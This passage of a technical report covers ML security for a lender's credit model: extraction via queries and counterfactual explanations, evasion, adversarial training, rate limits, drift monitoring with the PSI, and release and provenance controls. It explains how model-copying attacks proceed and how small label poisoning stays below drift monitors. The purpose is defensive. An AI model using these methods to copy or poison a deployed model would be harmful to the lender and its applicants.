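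Copying a 26-leaf tree trained on German loans took 1,722 queries, and copying a 318-leaf tree trained on tax records took 101,057. These counts fell to 1,150 and 29,609 when the service accepted incomplete inputs, because its answers showed which column the tree tested next. *TrEEStealer* (2026) notes that an operator can easily block this shortcut by refusing incomplete queries, and that a later attack needed even more queries for slightly better copies.

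The lender's model combines many trees. If it has 500 trees with 63 tests each (invented numbers), it contains 31,500 tests, and at ten queries per test an exact copy would take about 315,000 queries. The real number could be lower because many tests share a threshold, or higher because the attacker sees only the total score and can't tell which tree caused a change. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that ensembles would resist copying better but did not test any.

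Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) found a faster way, which they describe in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*. Their attack relies on counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant the smallest change that would have altered the decision:

1. The attacker submits an application from the middle of the range of possible values.
2. The service replies with the nearest application that gets the opposite decision, for example the same one with debts of 45% of income instead of 50%.
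3. This reveals a threshold at 45%, so he divides the range there and repeats the first two steps in each part.
4. When the service finds no such application within a part, he knows that everyone in that part gets the same decision.

An answer that includes an explanation reveals a threshold that would otherwise take about ten queries to find. Khouna and colleagues used such answers to copy the decisions of single trees and random forests perfectly. For single trees, their method needed far fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' method, often a tenth as many or less. It also covers boosted trees in theory, but they ran it only on single trees and forests, and tested the forests on a dataset with five features. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the columns' threshold counts, which could be enormous with 40 columns. The attack also requires the service to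 give the best possible explanation within any range the attacker chooses, which few lenders would offer.

Other recent attacks exploit the hardware. TrEEStealer observes traces that a decision tree leaves while it runs in a protected area of the processor, and *BarkBeetle* (2025) describes an attack that deliberately causes faults in the calculation. A broker who has only API access cannot use either attack.

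An attacker probably doesn't need an exact copy. BarkBeetle distinguishes between a copy that behaves identically to the original, one that closely imitates it, and one that only matches its accuracy at the task. A competitor would be satisfied with matching accuracy. A broker wants a copy that is right about applicants near the limit, and a few thousand scored applications from his own files might give him that. The large numbers for exact copying are therefore a poor measure of the lender's safety.

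### Checking the inputs

The most useful control against evasion is to check values against records that the applicant didn't supply, such as payslips, bank statements and the bureau's file. An attacker can't manipulate the columns that are checked this way. This is the only control in this section that works even if the attacker has a perfect copy of the model.

Checking everything would be slow and expensive, so the lender should start with the columns that applicants control and the model relies on. Suppose 28 of the 40 columns come from the credit bureau and the lender's own records, and 12 come from the application form. The data scientists can take 1,000 refused applications, vary only those 12 columns within believable limits, and count how many the model would approve. If changes to income account for most of the approvals, checking payslips is worth the cost. If changes to loan purpose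 do, dropping that column may be cheaper than verifying every applicant's stated purpose.

Range and consistency rules take much less effort. The service should reject negative incomes, missing fields and unknown categories, and it should calculate the instalment itself instead of accepting the broker's figure. These rules stop attack programs that send invalid values and block the shortcut that relies on incomplete queries, but they don't stop an attacker who knows them, as the 2,832 valid applications show. NIST's list of candidate controls for its overlay includes one that restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, but it has no guidance for predictive models yet.

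Clipping extreme values is not a substitute for other defenses against evasion, because a good attack uses ordinary values. Zeng and colleagues clipped every number more than three standard deviations from the average. This changed nothing on the loan dataset, and on the other three datasets the neural network did worse under attack than it had without clipping.

### Training on altered applications

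In *FraudBench*, adversarial training raised the neural network's PR-AUC on the loans under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, about what the undefended network scored without an attack. However, Zeng and colleagues trained and tested the network with the same attack method, so a different attack might be more effective.

The results of Djilani and colleagues are less consistent. Adversarial training raised the share of positive loans that one neural network, RLN, recognised under attack from almost none to 63%. But STG, initially the most robust network, dropped from 52.6% to 13.4%, and TabNet no longer recognised any positive loans, even without an attack. These percentages are recall, which ignores false alarms, so a model can improve its figure by refusing more people.

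One defence for foundation models replaces some of the labelled rows with altered ones. This raised TabPFNv2's recall on attacked loans from 9.0% to 41.2%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary loans. Because the model's parameters stay the same, a lender that uses such a model could try this without retraining it.

Neither study applied adversarial training to boosted trees. The lender can do so by running a search attack on its own model, adding the altered applications that fooled it to the training data with their true labels, and retraining. It then has to attack the new model too, since the old altered applications won't reveal the new model's weak spots.

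### Rounding or withholding the score

HITRUST suggests rounding or leaving out the confidence that a system reports, and using broader output classes. It makes the application provider solely responsible for this, so a lender can't rely on its model supplier's certificate.

Rounding makes the 41-query attack less accurate but doesn't stop it. If the service returns whole percentages, the first two answers become 5% and 10%, and the attacker estimates the weight of a missed payment as 0.75 instead of 0.70. He can reduce the error with more queries. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on logistic regression models with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, though they were still far better than copies based on decisions alone.

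An attacker can copy a model even if the service returns only "approved" or "refused". Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average to copy a logistic regression from decisions alone, fifty times as many as with exact probabilities. With about 830 queries, their copy agreed with the original more than 99% of the time.

Rounding works better against attacks on single trees, because it makes more leaves share a score. Rounding to three or four decimal places was enough to seriously weaken the attack on four of the six classification trees that Tramèr and colleagues tested. Coarser scores also slow down a broker who probes the limit. With exact scores, he sees after every attempt whether he is getting closer, but with five risk bands, he sees no change until the application crosses into another band. Coarser scores reveal less to someone attempting membership inference, too.

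Adding random noise to the scores is a worse choice for a lender. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) warns that the noise has to disrupt copying without making the model much less useful to honest users. If the service draws new noise for each call, an attacker can average it out by repeating a query, and two identical applicants may get different decisions.

### Rate limits and alerts

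HITRUST requires a limit on both the total number of calls a user can make and their rate, but leaves the numbers to the organisation. The effect of a limit depends on the model behind it:

| Calls allowed per day | 41-query copy of a logistic regression | 1,722-query copy of a small tree | 315,000-query copy of the lender's trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | First day | 2 days | 315 days |
| 100 | First day | 18 days | Over 8 years |
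| 10 | 5 days | 173 days | Over 80 years |

A daily limit does not protect the logistic regression from copying. The lender would have to allow each broker fewer than 41 calls over the model's lifetime, and a busy broker has more customers than that in a month. A lender that returns exact probabilities from such a model should assume that its brokers can copy it, and should rely on checking the inputs.

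For the lender's trees, a limit of 1,000 requests makes exact copying impractical, especially as the model changes every month. It doesn't prevent a rough copy, and it is far too high to stop a broker who resubmits one person's application thirty times. The lender also needs a limit per applicant, for example three scored versions in 30 days, after which a loan officer must approve any further attempt. The service should identify applicants by a verified identity number, because a broker can vary the spelling of a name. Some honest applicants will reach the limit when they correct a mistake or reconsider the amount, so the loan officer must respond quickly.

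The lender can enforce such a limit only if it keeps a log. For each call, the log should record the broker, the applicant, all the submitted values, the model version, the answer and whether a loan followed. Three alerts would cover most of the register:

- The same applicant appears with different values for something that should be stable, such as an income of $3,000 from one broker and $3,800 from another.
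- A broker changes one field at a time in a series of otherwise identical applications.
- A broker requests many scores but arranges hardly any loans, as someone would who was copying the model for a competitor.

Too few defences compare several brokers, as the first alert does. According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), most deployed defences against extraction analyse one account at a time, so attackers can divide the work between accounts. The lender has an advantage over most API operators because it knows its brokers and has contracts with them. It can forbid copying in those contracts and close an account with little formality.

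*Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017) tested extraction warnings against two kinds of attacker, one who sends random queries and one who uses Tramèr and colleagues' method for trees. Random queries look odd because they describe people who don't exist. Queries about forty-one real applicants look like those a large broker would send on an ordinary morning, so any alert on the inputs that catches them will also catch honest brokers.

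The log holds the incomes and debts of many people, including some who never borrowed, so it needs a deletion date and the same protection as the loan table.

### What brokers and refused applicants need to know

Brokers will object to coarser scores because an exact score lets them tell a customer whether a slightly smaller loan would be cheaper, which is honest and useful advice. The lender can meet much of this need with a decision, a price and a risk band, while keeping the exact probability for its own loan officers. If the price depends directly on the score, though, a broker can work backwards from an interest rate of 11.37% as easily as from a probability, so the lender has to set prices by band as well.

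Refused applicants need an explanation, and the lender may not be free to withhold it. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles them to the specific reasons for the refusal. Khouna and colleagues mention the transparency rules in the EU AI Act and use credit decisions as an example of where counterfactual explanations help people, by telling refused applicants what to change.

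The same explanations made their attack possible, but a lender can give reasons without revealing thresholds. "Your debts are too high for your income" is a specific reason. "We would have approved you at 45%" is more helpful, but it also lets the next applicant know what to write on the form. If the lender has checked incomes and debts independently, revealing the threshold does little harm, because applicants can use it only by paying off some debt. For columns that nobody checks, such as the purpose of the loan, the lender should name the factor without saying which answer would have been approved.

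The lender should also limit how often people can get explanations. It can send one to the applicant after each formal decision and leave explanations out of the brokers' API. Someone using explanations to map the model then has to file a complete application, in a real person's name, for every threshold.

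## Detecting drift and telling it apart from an attack

Even if the lender verifies every application and limits every broker's calls, its scores can become wrong because borrowers change while the model stays the same. Some attacks produce the same symptoms, so the lender needs a measure that detects changes worth investigating and a way to work out what caused them.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift can affect the inputs, the rate of outcomes or the relation between the two. In this invented example, the lender divides its applicants into those with low and those with high debts:

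| Situation | Share with high debts | Default rate, low debts | Default rate, high debts | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the lender trained the model | 50% | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| Drift in the inputs | 80% | 2% | 8% | 6.8% |
| Drift in the outcome rate | 51.6% | 4.1% | 15.5% | 10% |
| Drift in the relation | 50% | 2% | 14% | 8% |

*Drift in the inputs*, or covariate drift, is a change in who applies. In the second row, a new broker has started sending applicants with higher debts. The model still estimates their risk correctly, so the lender should expect more refusals but no loss of accuracy. In practice, accuracy may also fall if the training data included few people like the new applicants.

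*Drift in the outcome rate* changes how many people default, but not the typical characteristics of those who default or those who repay. In the third row, a recession has doubled the number of defaulters. The model still ranks applicants correctly, but all its probabilities are too low. The lender may be able to correct them by adjusting the constant in the last step of the calculation.

*Drift in the relation*, or concept drift, means that the same application now carries a different risk of default. In the last row, interest rates have risen, and people with high debts default more often than people with the same figures did before. The rule the model learned is out of date, so the lender has to retrain the model on loans made since the change.

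The overall default rate rises in all three cases, so the lender can't use it to tell them apart. The lender can't rely on the inputs either. When defaults double in the third row, the share of applicants with high debts changes by only 1.6 percentage points, and in the last row it doesn't change at all.

### The population stability index

Lenders usually measure drift in the inputs with the population stability index, or PSI. They divide a column into bins and compare the current share of applicants in each bin, p, with the share in a reference period, q:

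PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose the lender divides its reference applicants into four equal bins by their debts as a share of income. This month's applicants fall into the same bins differently:

| Debts as a share of income | Reference | Now | Difference | Logarithm of the ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 25% | 40% | +0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second quarter | 25% | 30% | +0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
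| Third quarter | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest quarter | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |

The products add up to about 0.23. The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another. Sixty per cent of the total comes from the highest quarter, so the lender should start by asking where the heavily indebted applicants have gone.

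To check for drift, the lender should compare new applicants with earlier applicants, or newly approved borrowers with earlier approved borrowers. Its training table contains only people it approved, so comparing all new applicants with that table would show a difference even if the applicant pool had not changed.

The monitor should compare each month with a fixed period as well as with the month before. For small changes, the drift index grows with the square of the shift, so twelve equal monthly steps in the same direction, each with an index of 0.002, produce an index of about 0.29 over the year. A monitor that looks back only one month would never raise an alarm.

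The index for a column becomes infinite when a bin is empty in one of the two periods, as happens if the lender adds "solar panels" to its list of loan purposes. Merging rare categories avoids this, but the lender should still get a separate alert for values it has never seen.

### Where the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 come from

By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The lender's index of 0.23 therefore counts as a small change, although the share of applicants in the highest bin has fallen by more than half.

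du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, trace these thresholds to Lewis, who named the index in the 1990s. They are a rule of thumb. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that people use them without reference to how often they cause a false alarm or miss a real change.

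Both rates depend on the number of applicants and bins, which the thresholds ignore. With ten bins and 5,000 applicants a month, chance alone would push the index above 0.004 in only about one month in fifty. An index of 0.05 would then be firm evidence of a change, yet the rule calls it nothing. With ten bins and 50 applicants from a single broker, chance alone would push the index above 0.25 in roughly one month in five. (Both figures are approximations that treat the reference shares as exact.)

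A statistical test takes the sample size into account, but it answers a different question. It gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a customer base that goes from 50% men to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gives a probability of 0.15%, so an analyst would conclude that the population had changed. The same half-point difference looks quite different in smaller samples:

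| Customers now | PSI | Probability of such a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 32% |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.15% |

The change is equally unimportant in every row. With enough customers, a test will flag almost any column, because no population stays exactly the same.

du Pisanie and colleagues propose two measures that don't grow with the sample. One is the overlap, the sum of the smaller share in each bin, which is 80% for the lender's four bins. That is easy to explain to a board. The other is a weighted effect size, which happens to be 0.23 here as well, but they suggest treating anything above 0.1 as practically significant. By that rule, the lender's "small" change is more than twice the limit.

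The lender can set better thresholds from its own records by calculating the index for each column in every month of a quiet year, then setting that column's alarm a little above the highest value. It can also leave out bins in which it refuses every applicant, as du Pisanie and Visagie suggested in an earlier paper, because the model's accuracy for those applicants doesn't affect any loan.

### Waiting for the defaults

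All of this is necessary because the lender cannot measure accuracy at the time it makes a loan. If 1,000 new borrowers have an average predicted risk of 5%, the lender should see about 50 defaults, but it has to wait twelve months to count them. If the relation changes in January, the lender learns the outcomes of the first loans made under the new conditions the following January, after approving a year of loans with outdated scores.

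Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the usual delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Solozobov also notes that neither SR 11-7, the American guidance on model risk, nor the EU AI Act explains how to monitor a model during that time.

A lender can detect drift sooner by checking early payments. Suppose 2% of its borrowers have usually missed a payment within three months. The lender would then expect 60 of its latest 3,000 borrowers to do so, and if 105 do, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. The lender should make this comparison within score bands. If people who scored 5–8% miss more early payments than people with the same scores used to, a riskier mix of applicants can't explain the increase, and the scores have probably become too low.

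Some tools estimate accuracy from the scores alone. If the scores are accurate probabilities, a batch of applicants with scores near 0% or 100% should produce few errors, and a batch with scores near 50% should produce many. *FMMO* (2026) objects that such an estimate can indicate that a model is getting worse, but not why or for which groups. A more basic problem for the lender is that the estimate doesn't change if the true risk behind a 10% score rises to 15%, because the model keeps giving the same scores.

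### How well alarms predict a loss of accuracy

Published accounts of deployed models that failed because of drift tend to give little detail. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, mention diagnostic models that COVID-19 made invalid and credit scores that deteriorated when markets changed, but they give no figures for either. The loan records of Lending Club, an American online lender, provide more detail, although they show how researchers' models would have performed rather than how the company's own models did.

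*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) trained XGBoost on loans from 2007–2016 and tested it on later ones. The index for revolving credit use, the share of their credit lines that applicants had drawn, rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, well above the usual alarm threshold. But the model ranked borrowers as well as before, with an AUC of 0.709 in 2017 and 0.711 in 2018. A lender that retrained because of this alarm would have had no loss in ranking performance to fix.

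PR-AUC, the measure for rare positive cases, fell from 0.41 in 2017 to 0.30 in 2018, but the model did not get worse relative to random guessing. Guessing scores a PR-AUC equal to the default rate, which fell from 23.1% to 15.8%, so the model did 1.8 times as well as guessing in 2017 and 1.9 times as well in 2018. Tiwari also attributes part of the fall in PR-AUC to the change in the default rate.

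Even that default rate is uncertain. Solozobov, using records from the same company, puts it at 25% for 2018. Tiwari kept only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or the company had written off. Solozobov's data has about 7,000 more loans for that year, nearly all counted as defaults, so they are probably loans that were late but not yet written off. A lender has to choose one definition of default before it measures drift in the outcome rate, and apply it to loans of the same age.

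A model can also keep ranking cases equally well while its predicted probabilities become less accurate. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that three models ranked later loans at least as well as loans from their own period, but their Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by almost 0.05. A higher default rate could explain this without any change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The less accurate probabilities still hurt a lender that sets prices by risk, and a monitor that tracks only AUC, which measures ranking, would miss the change.

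The alarms can also fail to go off when they should. Lafrance and colleagues trained XGBoost on a survey of technology workers to predict who had sought mental health treatment. They then simulated similar survey answers and gradually weakened the link between saying that a condition interferes with work and seeking treatment. The distribution of answers stayed the same, but fewer of the simulated respondents sought treatment. The model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

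Three kinds of input monitor gave no reliable warning, although one crossed its threshold repeatedly, because its crossings did not track the damage. Over 50 repetitions, precision fell below 0.70 once the link had weakened by about a third on average, with a range from roughly a fifth to well over two-fifths. The simulation was designed to keep the inputs unchanged, so it shows that such a failure is possible but does not measure how often it happens. A lender could run a similar simulation before release to find which relations its model depends on most, and then monitor early payments for the borrowers concerned.

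Solozobov ran a harsher test by training a logistic regression on loans from 2008 and monitoring it for ten years without retraining:

| What Solozobov did to the later loans | Effect on the monitors |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The combined alarm stood at "critical" every year from 2011 to 2018 |
| Added noise to incomes and two other columns | The separate indices rose, but the combined alarm changed in only one year out of ten |
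| Flipped 3–25% of the repayment labels | No change at all, in any year |

The last result follows from the design, since the monitors don't use the labels, but it shows that a model can be inaccurate while its dashboard is quiet. The second row matters more for security. Ordinary drift had already pushed the combined alarm to its maximum, so the added damage hardly registered. A lender that leaves an alarm on red for years has in effect turned it off, because damage from an attacker would hardly register either.

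In practice, statistical tests for drift can flag changes that are unimportant. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered to the business.

Newer methods try to raise an alarm only for harmful changes. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between several models as the warning sign, and reports few false alarms on standard benchmarks and hospital data. This makes sense for unfamiliar applicants, because models trained on the same loans may well disagree about them. It helps less when the relation changes, because models that all learned last year's rule will keep agreeing. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, by Tan of American Express (2025), adapts the control charts that factories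 use to spot faulty production. The paper's evidence comes from simulations, so the lender should try the method on its own past loans before relying on it.

### Finding the cause of an alert

According to data-security guidance from the NSA and allied agencies (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025), gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack.

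This is a reasonable first guess, but it fails in both directions. The guidance's own first example of drift is a data element that switches from miles to kilometres, which happens overnight and involves no attacker. Meanwhile, an employee who relabels 30 loans a month, or a ring that takes out loans and makes every payment for a year, produces a slow change or none that anyone would notice. The lender needs to look at more than speed:

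| Clue | Data fault | Real change | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The day of a software or supplier change | Often gradual, but a new broker can start on a Monday | Sudden or very slow, as the attacker chooses |
| Who is affected | Everyone whose data passed through the same step | A recognisable group, such as one region or age group | One broker, one staff account, or applicants close to the limit |
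| Original documents | Contradict the table | Agree with the table | Contradict the form, or agree with it after many resubmissions |
| Other columns | Usually stay the same | Related columns move as well | Columns that nobody verifies move most |

Suppose the index of 0.23 for debts as a share of income has just set off an alert. The lender could proceed as follows:

1. *Keep the evidence.* Save the applications, the logs and the model version behind the alert, and hold back the next scheduled model until someone knows the cause. Otherwise the training job may learn from the faulty or false rows.
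2. *Locate the change.* Recalculate the index by day, broker, branch and software version. A change that began at 2 a.m. on the 14th for all brokers calls for a different investigation from one that affects a single broker.
3. *Look for a data fault.* Take 30 applications and recalculate the figure by hand from the original documents. The bureau may have left one bank's debts out of its file, or a new form may ask for income per year where the old one asked for income per month. This takes an hour or two, so it comes first.
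4. *Look for a real change, and confirm it from a second source.* If a new broker claims to serve well-paid professionals, their payslips should show it. A plausible story isn't enough, because an attacker can have one too.
5. *Look for an attack, even if step 4 has turned something up.* Check whether the incomes on the forms have risen while the debts reported by the bureau have stayed the same, whether applicants bunch just below the limit, and who has edited old records. A real influx of new customers is good cover for false applications.
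6. *Write down the cause and test it later.* If the lender decided that the new applicants really were safer, their early payments should confirm it within a few months.

Some alerts don't fit any of the three columns. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new credit provider that runs credit checks on the whole population for a marketing campaign. Everyone then has one more credit enquiry on file, and a model that treats recent enquiries as a bad sign scores everyone as riskier, although nobody's circumstances have changed. The data is correct and there is no attacker, but the enquiry count no longer measures what it did. The lender has to stop using it or adjust it until the effect has passed.

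If the lender can't explain an alert after these steps, it should treat the alert as a possible attack. This requires some extra checks on new applications, but mistaking an attack for drift lets false rows into the next model's training data.

### Three poisoned rows

The procedure starts only after an alert, and a small poisoning attack won't cause one. Suppose a training table has 200,000 loans in four equal bins, and an attacker overwrites one row from each of the last three bins so that all three rows land in the first. The first bin's share becomes 25.0015%, each of the others becomes 24.9995%, and the index is about 0.000000001. The attacker would have to move about 29,000 rows this way to raise the index to 0.1.

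An employee who relabels 400 of the table's 10,000 defaults as repaid damages the model far more, but the change is hardly more visible. All 40 input columns are unchanged, so their indices are exactly zero. The index for the label column, if the lender calculates one, is about 0.0001, the same as for the half-point change in the share of men.

These attacks work because a model can react strongly to a few rows in one place, whereas the index measures the whole table. Lower thresholds wouldn't help, since ordinary monthly variation is many times larger than the attacker's effect on the index. The lender has to rely on the checks of individual rows, such as comparing labels with payment records and new applications with the training data. Solozobov describes a similar limit for evasion, which these monitors can't detect if the attacker keeps the overall distribution of the inputs the same.

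### Does drift belong to security?

Published schemes differ on whether to treat drift as a security risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies name it as one of three main areas of data-security risk in AI, along with the data supply chain and maliciously modified data. They recommend monitoring inputs and outputs, retraining regularly and correcting errors in the data. HITRUST gives drift as a reason AI systems may need more frequent maintenance, but doesn't include it in its list of 13 threats. NIST's draft overlay falls between these positions. It mentions drift as something a minor configuration change could introduce, and calls for an incident response when activity falls outside performance thresholds, because such activity may indicate an attack.

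The case for leaving drift out of a security certificate is that no attacker causes it. Security teams know how to remove intruders but can do little about drift caused by a recession. If the certificate covered every reason a model might be wrong, security assessors would have to judge the quality of the lender's statistics, which most aren't trained to do. And a security team that receives twenty drift alerts a month, nearly all harmless, will soon stop reading them.

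The agencies counter, reasonably, that when an alert arrives, the lender doesn't yet know its cause. A rise in stated incomes could come from better customers or a dishonest broker, and somebody has to investigate before anyone can say whose job it was. If the data scientists assume that every change is drift, they will likely retrain on the latest data, which is what a poisoner would want.

It is probably best to treat drift as a model-quality problem and drift detection as a security control that the data science and security teams share. At the lender, the data scientists would own the monitors and handle the first four steps of an investigation. The security team would take over when a change is concentrated in one broker or staff account, when documents contradict the forms, or when nobody has found a cause within, say, five working days. It would also get a monthly list of the alerts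 that the data scientists closed as harmless, and reopen a few at random.

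## Approving, tracing and reversing model changes

A drift alert often leads to retraining, and the lender also retrains on a monthly schedule. Each new model can change who gets a loan. Code reviewers compare the old code with the new, but the March and April models can come from identical code and differ only because the table changed, and nobody reviews its 200,000 rows line by line.

Two controls in NIST's draft overlay address this. Under CM-2 (baseline configuration), an organisation keeps an agreed description of its system's setup. NIST extends this to machine-learning libraries, data and pipeline settings, and models that change over time. The lender can't put one fixed model file in its baseline, but it can list what should stay the same from month to month: the 40 columns, the library versions, the depth of the trees, the rule for filling in missing incomes, and the 8% predicted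 risk above which it refuses applicants. In its draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* of December 2025, NIST also wants organisations to manage training settings as strictly as software.

Under CM-4 (impact analysis), the organisation works out what a change will do before making it. The overlay extends the analysis to the data pipeline and the model's behaviour. The lender therefore has to analyse every retraining, even when the code has not changed.

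HITRUST requires the organisation to document, test and approve every model change before deployment, but leaves the choice of tests to its software change policy. NIST lists change control, separate test environments and limits on who can make changes among the candidates for its overlay, but has not yet given guidance on them. The lender therefore has to write its own release procedure.

### A release procedure for a retrained model

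The dates and figures from here on are invented.

1. *Freeze the data.* On the 1st of the month, the job copies the training table to a read-only snapshot and calculates its hash. Training and all later checks use this snapshot, because loan officers keep editing the live table.
2. *Compare the new model with the live one* on the protected reference set, overall and for groups named in advance, such as self-employed borrowers, borrowers under 25 and each large broker's customers.
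3. *List every loan whose decision flips.*
4. *Run both models side by side* on two weeks of real applications, with only the old one deciding.
5. *Have someone other than the builder approve or reject the model.*

Suppose the reference set contains 3,000 loans, 150 of which defaulted. A decision is correct if the model refuses a borrower who defaulted or approves one who repaid.

| | Self-employed | Everyone else | All |
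|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 400 | 2,600 | 3,000 |
| Correct decisions, old model | 333 (83%) | 2,292 (88%) | 2,625 (87.5%) |
| Correct decisions, new model | 297 (74%) | 2,382 (92%) | 2,679 (89.3%) |
| Good borrowers refused, old model | 52 of 370 | 248 of 2,480 | 300 of 2,850 |
| Good borrowers refused, new model | 89 of 370 | 160 of 2,480 | 249 of 2,850 |

The new model raises overall accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, but it refuses 24% of good self-employed borrowers, up from 14%. A lender that checked only overall accuracy would release it.

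The lender can use the list of flips to check whether this could be chance. Among the 370 self-employed borrowers who repaid, the new model refuses 45 whom the old one approved and approves 8 whom the old one refused. If retraining had only shuffled borderline cases, the 53 flips should divide about evenly, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 45 to 8 would be less than one in a million. The lender needs a strict threshold for this test, because testing 20 groups at a one-in-twenty threshold would produce about one false alarm a month.

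Reading the flipped cases may also reveal the cause. Most of the newly refused borrowers have no monthly income on file, and the pipeline now fills that gap with zero instead of the average. The lender restores the old rule, retrains the model on the same snapshot and repeats the comparison.

The side-by-side run includes applications the lender refuses, whereas the reference set contains only loans it made. The outcomes of the new applications aren't known yet, so the lender compares the two models' approval rates. If both models approve about 70% of 2,500 applications, but one broker's approval rate jumps from 62% under the old model to 81% under the new one, someone should check that broker's old loans for edited labels before the new model goes live. The two-week delay matters little to this lender because its newest labels are already a year old. A payments company that learns about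 fraud within days might run both models for only a few hours.

HITRUST's model-change requirement doesn't specify who must approve a change. The lender's own policy should bar the model's builder from approving it, because the builder wants the model released and could be the attacker. The lender should also enforce this rule through access rights. The training job's account should not be able to write to the production store, and the release tool should accept only a file whose hash the approver has signed, so that an intruder with an engineer's password can't simply replace the model.

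Monthly approvals can easily become a formality. To prevent this, the lender can set limits beforehand. For example, it might require that no named group's rate of wrongful refusals rise by more than three percentage points. The release tool then blocks any model that exceeds the limits, so the approver can concentrate on the cases that the new model decides differently from the old one. If the approver rejects the new model, the old one stays live for another month.

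### Tying each model to its data, settings and code

The link that HITRUST requires between dataset, pipeline settings and model leaves out the code, which comes under a separate version-control requirement. It is more useful to put everything in one record:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Credit model for April, with the file's hash |
| Data | Snapshot of 1 April, 200,000 rows, with its hash |
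| Code | Exact version of the training and pipeline code |
| Libraries | Exact version of each one |
| Settings | 500 trees, minimum leaf size, rule for missing incomes, random seed |
| Release | Test results, flipped cases, approver's name |
| Use | Live from 15 April to 14 May, with a limit of 8% |

The last row matters because the limit is not part of the model file, and moving it from 8% to 9% could change more decisions than retraining does. To check that the record is complete, someone can occasionally use it to rebuild an old model and compare the rebuilt model's scores with the original's.

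The lender should keep the whole snapshot as well as its hash. It can use the hash to check that a file is unchanged, but not to find out which loans the file contained. At eight bytes a value, a snapshot of 200,000 rows and 41 columns takes up about 66 MB, so a year of snapshots needs little storage. The snapshots hold personal data, so they need secure storage and a deletion date.

The lender can connect models to decisions using its existing log of brokers' calls, which records the model version behind each answer. HITRUST also requires recording the time and origin of each request. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) adds that an organisation should be able to track which user inputs went into its training data. If the training table keeps the application number, the lender can find every row that came from a dishonest broker.

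### Which models and decisions did a bad row touch?

On 3 February, an employee relabels 400 defaulted loans as repaid. The lender finds out on 20 June and works through its records:

1. It searches the snapshots for the false labels and finds them in those of 1 March, April, May and June.
2. The version records show that four models learned from these snapshots, and that the first went live on 15 March.
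3. The prediction log shows that the four models scored about 16,000 applications.
4. The data scientists restore the true labels in copies of the four snapshots, retrain with the original code and settings, and score the 16,000 applications again. The corrected models would have refused 290 applicants whom the lender approved, and approved 35 whom it refused.

The third step finds the decisions exposed to the false labels, and the fourth finds those that probably changed because of them. With one false row instead of 400, the lender would still find 16,000 exposed decisions, but perhaps none that changed.

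Some of the 325 differences may be ordinary variation between training runs. The data scientists can estimate how many by retraining on the poisoned snapshots with a different random seed. If the new seed alone changes 60 decisions, the false labels probably explain most of the 325 differences, but not all.

This method depends on the model giving the same output whenever it gets the same input. Boosted trees do, although the Coalition for Secure AI warns that AI models generally don't, which is true of most chatbots. The lender can therefore recalculate any logged score from the stored model file. If the two scores differ, somebody may have replaced the file or edited the log.

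### Models that read live data

Reproducing a tabular foundation model's prediction requires a record of the labelled rows the model used as context, as well as the model version and the input. Suppose a loan officer adds a falsely labelled copy of his own application to the table at 14:02, applies at 14:03 and deletes the copy at 14:05. In Alparslan's experiments, such a copy was often enough to flip a prediction. An investigator who repeats the prediction that evening with the right model and application gets a different score and, without a record of the deleted row, can't tell why.

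Alparslan distinguishes between a frozen context, a fixed set of labelled rows that the model uses for every prediction, and a live context, which the model reads from a table that people are still editing. With a frozen context, the lender can record a hash of the rows with each prediction, much as it would record the hash of a trained model. With a live context, it has to record the state of the table at the time of each prediction and the version of the pipeline that chose the rows.

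What the log must record depends on how the system chooses its rows. If the model always reads the whole table, the log needs only a position in the append-only change record. Systems that retrieve only the rows most similar to the applicant can log each row's identifier and version, which for 500 rows would take only a few kilobytes per prediction. Alparslan also describes systems in which an AI agent assembles the rows in response to a request in ordinary language. Two similar requests might then produce different rows, so the log has to record which rows the agent selected. Whatever the method, people who can edit the table must not be able to edit the log.

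The lender can avoid most of this work by freezing the context once a day, after checking the new rows. One more day's delay hardly matters for default labels. But fraud labels can arrive within hours, so a fraud team has a better reason to read live data and do the extra logging.

### Responding to a suspected poisoning

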